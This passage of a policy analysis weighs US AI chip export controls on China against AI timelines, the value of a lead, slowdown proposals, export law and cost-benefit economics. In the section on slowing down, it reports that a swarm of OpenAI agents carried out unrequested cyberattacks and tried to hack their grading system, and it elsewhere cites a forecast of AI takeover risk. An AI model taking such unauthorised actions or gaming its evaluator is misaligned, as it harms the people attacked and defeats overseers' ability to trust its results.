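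Beijing appears to have chosen a compromise that suits Huawei. Chinese developers can use scarce H200s for training, where Huawei is weakest, while the much larger demand for inference goes to Chinese chips such as the 950PR. Beijing's limits leave Chinese chipmakers with plenty of customers even when Washington allows exports.

### Whether China would have replaced American chips anyway

China wanted to make its own chips before the controls began. CSIS estimates that Beijing has put $150 billion of public money into its chip programme, so it would probably have kept trying to replace American suppliers even without the controls.

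But those efforts had achieved little. Chinese chips made up only about 30 per cent of domestic consumption in 2025, far below the programme's 70 per cent target for that year. The toolmakers' sudden gains after the controls are the best evidence that the controls made a difference. Some of those gains might have come anyway, since earlier subsidies take years to take effect and China has been building factories very quickly. CSIS also thinks the gains probably came mostly in equipment for older generations of chips, which matters less for AI.

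Beijing imposed its limits on the H200 after three years of US controls and months after the H20 cut-off. Before 2022 it had let Nvidia dominate the market. The limits are good evidence that relaxing the controls now will not restore Nvidia's position, but poor evidence that Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out if the United States had never imposed controls.

Most likely, Beijing already wanted to replace American chips, and the controls made it more determined and gave Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. The critics are probably right that American toolmakers have lost some of their future market as a result. Letting them sell more freely in China, as Triolo proposes, would take customers from their Chinese rivals but also help SMIC and China's memory makers produce more AI chips in the next few years.

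Even if the controls make China's chip industry grow faster, it could take years to make up for the lost imports. Suppose, hypothetically, that China makes 20 units of compute a year and imports 80. Without controls, imports stay at 80 and domestic output grows by 20 per cent a year. With controls, imports stop and domestic output grows by 50 per cent a year. With the controls, China would get less new compute in each of the first four years and more from the fifth. Its cumulative total would not catch up until the seventh year, or later if the imported chips would have improved in the meantime.

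## How soon transformative AI may arrive and what a lead is worth

In the earlier example, a hypothetical China makes 20 units of compute a year and imports 80, and a ban on imports raises the growth of its own output from 20 to 50 per cent a year. After three years under the ban, it has acquired 44 per cent as much compute in total as it would have without the ban. After ten years, it has acquired about 2.4 times as much. Two people could accept all these numbers and still disagree about the ban if one expects AI to transform the world in the third year and the other in the tenth.

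Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change economic growth or the military balance on the scale of an industrial revolution. People with "short timelines", who think it will probably arrive within a few years, tend to favour the controls. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" in those years.

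His argument depends on when China will be able to make enough good chips and when powerful AI will arrive. His view on the chips is fairly well supported by Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The arrival of powerful AI is much harder to predict.

### How long the controls take to work

Chip controls take roughly one to two years to affect AI models. If BIS blocks a shipment today, the Chinese buyer loses chips that it would have installed over the next few months, then used for experiments, a training run of perhaps three months, and testing. Customers notice the effect sooner, because a company can use a chip to serve them as soon as the chip is running.

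Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to affect AI than controls on chips. A factory has to install and adjust a new lithography machine before using it, and SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip. The chips then take another year or two to affect models, so blocking the delivery of an ASML machine today may make little difference to Chinese AI until about 2029 or 2030. Restrictions on servicing could work faster because they affect machines already in use.

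The main drawback of the controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips, but this effect takes even longer, because Chinese firms have to design the substitutes, build the factories and persuade developers to switch. Someone who expects transformative AI soon can therefore accept much of what critics say about substitution and still support the chip controls. The same person should care less about new equipment controls, unless they expect the contest over AI to continue into the 2030s.

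### Eight possible futures

Sullivan, who is now at Harvard, has since tried to set out how the right policy depends on the future of AI. He wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs that January, with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems in the US government. They ask three questions:

1. Will AI advance to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will progress level off for a long time?
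2. Will it be easy or hard for a rival to copy a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced models, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and imitating American advances later?

With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman suggest different priorities for each:

| Copying | China | If superintelligence is achievable | If progress levels off |
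|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them | Keep the controls, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect compute, trained models and key talent | Share AI with partners but keep its critical elements at home |
| Easy | Racing | Use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own | Expect little from the controls, which could even do harm |
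| Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block rivals | Spread American and allied systems abroad |

In this framework, the case for controls depends on more than the prospect of superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would keep controls in a world without superintelligence if copying were hard and China were racing. They also think chip controls would be "essentially useless" in a race to superintelligence if China had a viable alternative to American hardware. The ease of copying therefore matters about as much as the pace of progress. Controls themselves make copying harder, because a rival with fewer chips has more trouble catching up.

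Sullivan and Feldman do not say how likely each world is. They advise officials to plan for the one they think most likely and check that the plan would not be disastrous in the most dangerous ones. Their approach makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but an official who is unsure about superintelligence cannot use it to decide whether to approve a sale.

### Whether progress has levelled off

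A Brookings commentary argued in February 2026 that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. It expected further progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The leading models had become hard to tell apart, it said, and the Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips. The commentary concluded that President Trump was right to loosen export controls, because if superintelligence was not close, strict controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market.

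The claim about a plateau looks wrong ten months later. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This problem about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s.

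There are also signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, were now writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He has a company to promote, but he was citing the acceleration as a reason to slow down.

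Prominent researchers now expect very capable AI soon. In October, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*). In November, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*).

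These forecasts are about different things. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, Legg's "minimal AGI" is a lower bar, and Christiano was talking about people losing control of AI. None of them predicted when AI would change the military balance. Hassabis and Legg also work for a company that benefits from high expectations. But all three forecasts concern the next three years or so, when China will probably still be very short of good chips. If they are even roughly right, the timing strengthens the case for the controls.

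The evidence since February has done less to weaken the other half of the Brookings argument, that Chinese developers can keep up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and analysts put it weeks or months behind the best American models available to the public. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, superintelligence now looks more likely than it did in February, but copying does not look much harder. In a scenario where copying is easy and China is racing, they see chip controls mainly as a way to gain time.

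### Whether adoption sets the pace

Transforming the economy or the armed forces also requires people to use AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed of social change will depend more on how people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found a better way to test drugs.

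The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* finds that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Many systems that organisations use to make predictions about people still rely on simple statistics. One of its examples is a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

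Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating its own development. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is a good reason to be cautious about generalizing from the mathematical results, since a computer can check a proof but not judge whether a research question was worth asking. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

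If adoption is slow, a lead of a few months matters less and China has more time to replace American chips. But two uses central to the security case, AI research and hacking, face fewer of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. An AI developer can start using a new model in its own research almost at once, and hacking doesn't require anything like the clinical trials that delay new drugs. Wide adoption also takes a lot of chips, so a country with more compute could still have an advantage if the contest is long.

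### When new controls come too late

Timelines can also be too short for new controls to help. If AI becomes transformative in early 2028, a law that blocks chips from early 2027 has only a year to work, and blocking lithography machines makes no difference. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have.

Even perfect enforcement of export controls would take several years to make a large difference to China's total stock of AI chips. On Epoch AI's figures, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025 and added perhaps 1.3 million in 2026, roughly half of them from its own factories. If it adds the same number each year, it will have 4.6 million by the end of 2027. If the United States stopped all chip imports and smuggling at the start of 2027, China would have about 3.9 million by the end of that year, or 15 per cent less. By the end of 2029 the difference would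 be 28 per cent.

Lifting the existing controls would have a faster effect. If Chinese companies bought 26 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2027, as in IFP's mildest scenario, and that output did not grow, they would end the year with the equivalent of about 6.7 million H100s, nearly 50 per cent more than under the present controls. So for someone who expects transformative AI very soon, the case for keeping the ban on Blackwell chips is much stronger than the case for most of the new restrictions.

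Rules on renting are an exception because they apply to chips already installed, so an overseas data centre can stop serving a Chinese developer within days. New controls could also matter after the first transformative model appears, by limiting how many copies of such a model China could run.

### What a lead of some months buys

If American models stay six months ahead of Chinese ones, the gap in what they can do depends on how much AI improves in six months. If progress is slow, users may hardly notice the difference, but if AI is taking over its own development, the leader may be several generations ahead. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that nobody can ever close as the extreme case and do not assume it will happen.

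A short lead can become permanent only if AI does most AI research and extra compute keeps producing better ideas. The leader also has to keep those ideas secret and use the resulting models for something its rival cannot undo. AI has made progress towards the first condition. In November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successors without human involvement but might be able to in the near future.

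Secrecy may be harder to maintain. Sullivan and Feldman list several ways for a rival to catch up, including espionage, stolen or leaked models, distillation and better training methods on older hardware. Published models make catching up even easier. Once a Chinese company releases a model like Kimi K3 for anyone to download, an American developer cannot prevent other countries from having similar abilities. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and want governments to put much more effort into making society resilient to them.

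A developer can make its best model harder to copy by keeping it for internal use, since outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot query. The developer gives up the revenue from selling access but can still use the model to build a better one. A lasting lead is therefore most plausible if the leading developers stop releasing their best models. Governments would then learn even less about who is ahead by comparing public models.

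Slower military adoption could also cancel out a short lead. Suppose the United States gets a model that can coordinate drones six months before China, but its military takes four years to put the model into service and China's takes three. China would then have the system in service six months before the United States. The evidence from hospitals suggests that armies may also take years to trust such systems, since errors in both fields can kill people. But armies may accept more risk than hospitals, especially in wartime, and Anthropic reports that the PLA is already buying DeepSeek models.

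Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes a related objection to the idea of "leading in AI" in *The Race to What?* (2026). One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. A better model also does not supply the minerals, factories and trained engineers that an army needs for its drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. He gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure without American systems being able to detect or stop it.

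That example is also the one in which a lead of a few months is most likely to be valuable, because the leading country can fix its own software first. It would keep that benefit even if its rival then copied the model. The benefit would be much smaller if hospitals and power companies took a year to install the fixes.

### Whether a lead leaves room to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He had changed his mind by September, because AI research had accelerated and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them.

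Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The United States and other democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to make AI systems do what people intend.

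In Amodei's view, the controls give American developers time to be careful. Bauschard reports that Amodei argued democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. He therefore asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres.

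In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejected a pause and outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its next ones. His announcement of a delay in Anthropic's own training drew the most attention, and Lotz (2026) covered it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

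Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

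These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model. The same forecasting model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

If American developers alone observed the longer waiting period, the delay could use up most or all of a lead of several months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic hopes the United States can have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes the loopholes in the controls. That lead would be at least twice as long as the delay, which is a good argument for a larger lead if the controls can produce one.

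Amodei's limit may be too strict, though. Chinese developers that learn from American models cannot copy a model that nobody has built. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up, but would then have to run more of the expensive experiments themselves, with far fewer chips. The United States could probably slow down by somewhat more than its lead without falling far behind.

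A lead over China also does not make any American company slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other as well as with Moonshot, and neither can safely delay its work by six months just because both are six months ahead of China. That is why Amodei's second step requires coordination between companies. Without it, they could use the whole lead to compete with each other, and the controls would do little for safety.

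Lifland thinks the slowdown has to be much longer. He expects it to take many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and says the American lead is "nowhere near that long". No plausible chip control would produce such a lead, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious.

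### Whether the controls make an agreement harder

Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation, and Beijing's first reactions were hostile. China's commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

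A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI and wanted to act before their advantage became permanent. The controls would add to this danger if they convinced Chinese leaders that China had no other way to catch up. A small lead carries less of this risk but leaves less time for safety work.

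Criticism in state media is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. The two governments have cooperated to some extent while the controls were in force. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had taken steps to establish in September. But a hotline requires little from either government, whereas a limit on training would require each to check what the other's companies were doing. Sullivan and Feldman think mutual restraint would be fragile because it would need such checks and because either side could gain by breaking the agreement and racing ahead.

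The controls could also help bring about an agreement if China expected something in return for signing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Chip controls could serve as such a threat, but only if the US government were prepared to relax them in return for limits it could verify. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", but if the United States keeps the controls whatever China does, China gains no chips by agreeing to slow down.

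China might still agree because it feared losing control of its own AI. Lifland would test this by first trying very hard to negotiate. He would have American companies resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

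## How a government could weigh revenue against security

Officials who agree about when transformative AI will arrive could still disagree about how many lost sales a longer lead is worth. American law requires them to consider a control's economic cost and its security purpose, but it provides no method for comparing the two. Economists have begun to build models for making this comparison, but the results depend on probabilities that none of the models can supply.

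### What American law requires

The chip controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its statement of policy, the government may use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy." It may use them only as far as necessary to keep goods from adding significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms American security, or to significantly advance American foreign policy.

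This is a weak duty, because officials can consider a cost without showing that the benefits exceed it. A later paragraph is stricter. It says that national security depends on American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that such leadership depends on firms that can compete in world markets. It requires officials to apply controls so as "to avoid negatively affecting such leadership". Read literally, this would forbid any control that set back the American chip industry. But the act's objectives also include preserving American military superiority, and officials may use their powers only to further all of its objectives, so both critics and defenders of the chip controls can cite the act.

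The act also notes that one country's controls are generally less effective if buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere. This is a stronger objection to American controls on chipmaking equipment, where foreign firms compete, than to controls on AI chips.

In *AI Export Controls*, law student Cremean (2025) interprets the act as requiring an economic impact assessment before any control on AI. She points to its section on "emerging and foundational" technologies, which requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would keep it from spreading. That is close to a cost-benefit test, and the section also requires a public comment period. However, BIS issued its January 2026 rule on the H200 under its general powers and did not ask for comments first.

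A company that thinks BIS ignored the economic cost has little chance in court. Another part of the act (U.S. Code, 2021) exempts export controls from the usual public comment requirements and the usual grounds for judicial review. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Cremean found only one such challenge since 2018, in which FedEx objected to penalties for carrying packages that contained restricted goods. It lost at trial and on appeal. The trial court held that a purely economic burden did not affect a fundamental right, and asked only whether the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate government interest.

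Enforcing the duty to consider the economy is therefore mostly up to Congress. Before changing its regulations, BIS must notify two committees and explain why. By the end of each year it must also report on how the controls have affected security threats and American technological leadership.

### Whether chip rules receive a cost-benefit analysis

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, goes further than the act. Under the order, an agency may adopt a regulation only if it concludes, with reasons, that the benefits justify the costs, including benefits and costs that are hard to quantify. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules about exporting "non-defense articles", which include commercial AI chips. President Trump amended the order in February 2025, but BIS still applied it to the H200 rule the following January.

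The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classed that rule as "significant", but the published text contains almost no economic analysis. BIS estimated that exporters would submit 100 more licence applications a year and spend another 28.3 hours on them in total. That total looks too low, since BIS allows 29.7 minutes per application, or nearly 50 hours for 100 applications. BIS did not estimate Nvidia's additional sales or the risk from additional Chinese compute, although the rule's cap could allow about $50 billion of exports at $25,000 a chip.

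The Biden administration's rule on AI diffusion was little better in this respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) discusses the risks and benefits of spreading advanced AI at some length, from biological weapons to better access to education. Its section on regulatory requirements acknowledges the duty to assess all costs and benefits but quantifies only one effect, 800 additional submissions.

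BIS may have written a fuller analysis that it has not published. Agencies must send the White House's regulatory office an assessment of costs and benefits for every significant rule, according to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group. Triolo's complaint that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 package may therefore be wrong, but outsiders cannot check.

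Both administrations have made major changes with little outside scrutiny. In a letter published in January 2025 by NFTC (2025), an American trade association, industry representatives asked President Biden to stop issuing last-minute rules without consulting them. They had a financial interest in delay. The Trump administration then abandoned the diffusion rule through an even less formal process, by issuing a press release. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release was a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress.

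Some haste and secrecy are reasonable. Chinese companies could stockpile chips if BIS announced a ban two months in advance, and some of the evidence about military use is classified. But BIS could publish an analysis after a rule takes effect and leave out the classified parts.

### Where the security externality comes from

Economists generally want to know why a market fails before they recommend intervening in it. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi 2024) offers an explanation of why markets fail in national security. War harms both sides, so governments usually try to bargain instead. A country that would lose less from a conflict can hold out for a better deal, and Kooi calls this ability to withstand conflict "resilience". Firms affect their country's resilience whenever they invest or trade, but no market rewards them for the bargaining power they add or charges them for what they destroy.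 If selling H200s to Alibaba makes China more resilient, the United States may have to concede more in a later dispute, a loss that doesn't appear in Nvidia's accounts.

This theory does not always favour a ban. A country can also weaken its rival by trading freely in peacetime and threatening to stop in a conflict, because the rival then has more to lose. The country may even encourage its rival to make investments that would lose their value in a conflict. Kooi gives the example of Russia selling gas cheaply so that Germany invests in industries that need a lot of energy.

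The argument for keeping Chinese developers on CUDA is similar. But Germany needs new gas every day, whereas a chip keeps working for years after deliveries stop. Kooi's model also assumes that a government can commit in advance to what it will do in a conflict. The reversal of the H20 ban makes that doubtful.

Kooi also relies on the targeting principle, which is that a government should use the policy that acts most directly on the problem. If it wants more factories at home, it should subsidise investment in them instead of restricting trade. By the same logic, if the controls leave American chip firms with too little money for research, the government could fund the research directly. ITIF's model of a complete break with China predicts a fall of about $14 billion a year in research spending, which a subsidy of that size could replace. However, taxpayers would pay for the subsidy, and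 it would not bring back programmers who had left CUDA.

### How high an export tax should be

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, work out the best export tax for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The tax should be higher if more of the exports reach the foreign military, directly or inside other products, and lower if more of them come back inside imports, because the tax then raises prices at home. In their illustration, for each dollar of chips that American firms export to China, about 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and about 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics.

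In simplified form, the part of the tax that reflects security is:

*t* = (*w* × *m* − *d*) / *ε*

Here *m* is the military share, *d* is the share that returns home, and *w* is the weight the government puts on winning a conflict relative to domestic consumption. *ε* is how sharply foreign buyers cut their purchases when the price rises.

With their shares and invented values of 3 for *w* and 2 for *ε*, the tax is (3 × 0.20 − 0.10) / 2, or 25 per cent. If the government cared twice as much about winning, the tax would be 55 per cent. If Chinese buyers could switch to Huawei so easily that *ε* was 10, the tax would be 5 per cent, because a tax does little to weaken an army that can buy a good substitute. The same 25 per cent charge could therefore be far too low today, while China is short of good chips, and too high in ten years.

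A government that can only allow or forbid chip exports may do best to forbid them if the ideal tax is high enough. Alekseev and Lin describe such a ban as a second-best solution.

They also estimate how much the United States values winning a conflict with China. They assume that the government sets its military budget so that the last dollar of it is worth as much to the government as a dollar left with households. This gives a value of 2.5 times annual American output, or roughly $75 trillion. The figure is evidence of what the government is willing to spend, which may differ from what a defeat would cost, and it is sensitive to assumptions about existing stocks of weapons.

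In their simulations, American export restrictions are much more powerful when the whole Western coalition takes part, and shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. These results support working with allies and cracking down on smuggling. But industrial policy has about five times as much effect as trade policy, because countries make most of their military equipment at home. The model is also static, so it cannot show how fast Huawei would grow behind the controls or how an AI lead might compound.

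### Threats and retaliation

Alekseev and Lin take the probability of conflict as given. They contrast their approach with models by Christopher Clayton and colleagues and by Ernest Liu and David Yang, which specify how governments bargain with or coerce each other before markets settle.

In a model of coercion, threatening a control can be worthwhile even though imposing it would hurt domestic firms. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting off chips would cost American firms $30 billion, and that the threat has a 60 per cent chance of winning a Chinese concession worth $40 billion. If the threat fails, the United States carries it out. The expected gain is $24 billion and the expected cost is $12 billion, so the threat is worthwhile. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the expected gain falls to $16 billion and the expected cost rises to $18 billion, so the threat is not worthwhile.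 The threat itself may also lose firms money, because customers dislike doing business under it.

China can also make threats. *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry* (Quah, 2025) describes a preliminary model in which security concerns have little effect on policy until they reach a tipping point, after which their effect grows more than proportionally. Two great powers can then end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by restricting trade whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

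The autumn 2025 dispute over the Entity List and rare earths followed this pattern until both governments suspended their new rules. An estimate of a new control's cost should therefore include the cost of the likely response.

Quah also finds that small countries can have a large influence near the tipping point. The Netherlands and Japan might be in that position over chipmaking equipment.

### A charge, a cap or a ban

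The usual economic remedy for an externality is a charge equal to the harm. Suppose an H200 sells for $25,000 and costs $10,000 to make and sell, leaving a profit of $15,000. The United States gains $5,000 by allowing the sale if the expected harm is $10,000, but loses $35,000 if the expected harm is $50,000.

The current charge of $6,250 stops neither sale and only moves part of the profit from Nvidia to the Treasury. A charge of $50,000 would block the harmful sale unless the Chinese buyer was willing to pay at least $60,000, in which case the charge would cover the harm.

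The revenue from a charge on chip exports does not measure the harm to security. If a shortage doubled the price of an H200, a 25 per cent charge would double too, although the chip would be no more dangerous. A charge based on processing power would reflect the harm somewhat better, but a hospital and a weapons laboratory would still pay the same for the same chip. The revenue also prevents harm only if the government spends it on doing so.

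If Nvidia sold 2 million H200s, the most the January cap might allow, the charge would raise $12.5 billion. If those chips raised the probability of a $10 trillion harm by 0.125 percentage points, they would add $12.5 billion in expected harm, equal to the revenue from the charge.

A cap is safer than a charge if large quantities of chips are much more dangerous than small ones. Amodei, for example, worried little about tens of thousands of chips and a great deal about millions. If officials set a charge expecting it to limit sales to 200,000 chips, and Beijing then subsidises purchases, China might buy ten times as many. A cap would limit sales to 200,000 however much buyers were willing to pay. A charge is better if each additional chip does about the same harm and officials know little about demand, because the most valuable sales still go ahead and officials don't have to guess how many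 to allow.

The 1993 order requires agencies to consider "user fees or marketable permits" as alternatives to direct regulation. BIS could cap exports at 200,000 chips and auction the permits, and the government would then collect much of the extra money that Chinese buyers pay because chips are scarce. But an auction would probably violate the constitutional ban on export taxes and the act's ban on licence fees.

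A 25 per cent charge also does very little to discourage smuggling. American licensing and Beijing's import limits keep legal H200s scarce in China, so the Chinese price stays well above the American one and smugglers can earn far more than the $6,250 charge on each chip. If Chinese companies could legally buy as many H200s as they wanted, smugglers could save them at most the charge, and most H200 smuggling would stop. The charge has no effect on the smuggling of Blackwells, which Nvidia cannot legally sell to China.

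The larger this price gap is, the harder a restriction is to enforce. Suppose a smuggler buys 1,000 H200s for $25 million and sells them in China for $75 million. The act allows a criminal fine of $1 million, a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction and forfeiture of the proceeds, a total of about $126 million. If the authorities catch one shipment in ten, the expected penalty is less than $13 million, compared with a gain of $50 million. The act also allows up to 20 years in prison, which may be a better deterrent, but only for people American authorities can arrest.

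### A break-even example

Nobody can measure how much the controls reduce the risk, so a government can more easily ask how much they would have to reduce it to be worth their cost. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a one-year ban stops American firms from selling $50 billion of chips, of which $30 billion would have been profit, and is meant to prevent a harm that would cost the United States $10 trillion. The relevant cost of the ban is the $30 billion in lost profit, which is 0.3 per cent of the cost of the harm. The ban is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the harm by at least 0.3 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.7 per cent.

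If the harm can happen only with transformative AI, and there is a 30 per cent chance that such AI arrives while this year's chips still matter, the ban does no good in the other 70 per cent of cases, so it must cut the probability of harm by 1 percentage point in the cases where such AI does arrive.

Critics would object that this leaves out the long-run cost of losing customers to Huawei. If that expected loss is $70 billion, the total cost rises to $100 billion, and the break-even probability rises to 1 percentage point overall, or about 3.3 points given transformative AI.

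| Case | Cost of the ban | Break-even cut in probability | Break-even cut given transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit only | $30 billion | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| Lost profit and long-run market loss | $100 billion | 1 point | 3.3 points |
| Nine-tenths of the chips find other buyers, no market loss | $3 billion | 0.03 points | 0.1 points |
| Nine-tenths of the chips find other buyers, with market loss | $73 billion | 0.73 points | 2.4 points |
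| Full cost, but the harm is only $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10 points | 33 points |

If Nvidia can sell nine-tenths of the chips to other buyers at the same price, the lost profit almost disappears, but any long-run market loss remains. The dispute then depends mainly on the $70 billion figure for that loss, which is the hardest part of the cost to estimate. The figure should exclude customers Nvidia would have lost anyway because of Beijing's own limits.

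The size of the harm matters just as much. If the harm is $75 trillion, which is Alekseev and Lin's estimate of the value of winning a conflict, a ban that costs the full $100 billion would break even by cutting the probability of harm by only about 0.13 percentage points. If the harm is $1 trillion, the ban would need to cut that probability by 10 percentage points, which is so much that few people would support it.

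The calculation changes if the controls also raise some risks. Suppose a ban cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from Chinese AI by 1.5 percentage points but makes an equally costly war over Taiwan 0.8 points more likely. The net reduction of 0.7 points is worth $70 billion, so the ban is justified if it costs $30 billion in lost sales but not if it costs $100 billion. If the ban instead made the war 2 points more likely, it would add $50 billion of expected harm and would not be justified even if it cost nothing in sales.

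The same method works for smaller decisions. The profit on another 100,000 H200s would be $1.5 billion, so blocking the sale breaks even at 0.015 points, assuming no other buyer wants the chips. Officials who support a general ban could still approve such a sale if they thought a small batch would make very little difference to Chinese AI.

### Chips cannot be recalled, and customers may not return

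Officials can't get a chip back once it has reached a Chinese data centre, so they have a reason to delay approving exports if they expect better evidence soon.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow the sale of a batch of chips that would earn $30 billion. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the sale would cause $200 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $20 billion. Selling now therefore has an expected value of $10 billion and passes a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose the government will know within a year whether the sale is dangerous, and that by then some buyers will have left, so the batch will earn only $20 billion. If it waits, there is a 90 per cent chance that it can safely allow the sale, so waiting has an expected value of $18 billion and is the better choice.

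But waiting could also drive buyers to Huawei. If enough of them switch that the delayed batch would earn only $10 billion, waiting is worth $9 billion and the officials should sell now. A permanent loss of developers would reduce the value of waiting further. Both sides can therefore argue that the loss they fear is irreversible, and the right choice depends on which loss is larger and which lasts longer.

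Chips lose value as newer ones replace them, so an H200 sold today will matter much less in five years, while a Chinese software platform that has displaced CUDA could last for decades. But if a few years of extra compute let China overtake the United States during a decisive period, the effects could last much longer than the chips.

Rented computing power is easier to cut off than exported chips are to recover, and approving exports in small batches lets officials stop before many chips have been sold. A ban is also legally easy to lift, but customers may not come back afterward, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip.

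### Costs and harms that arrive later

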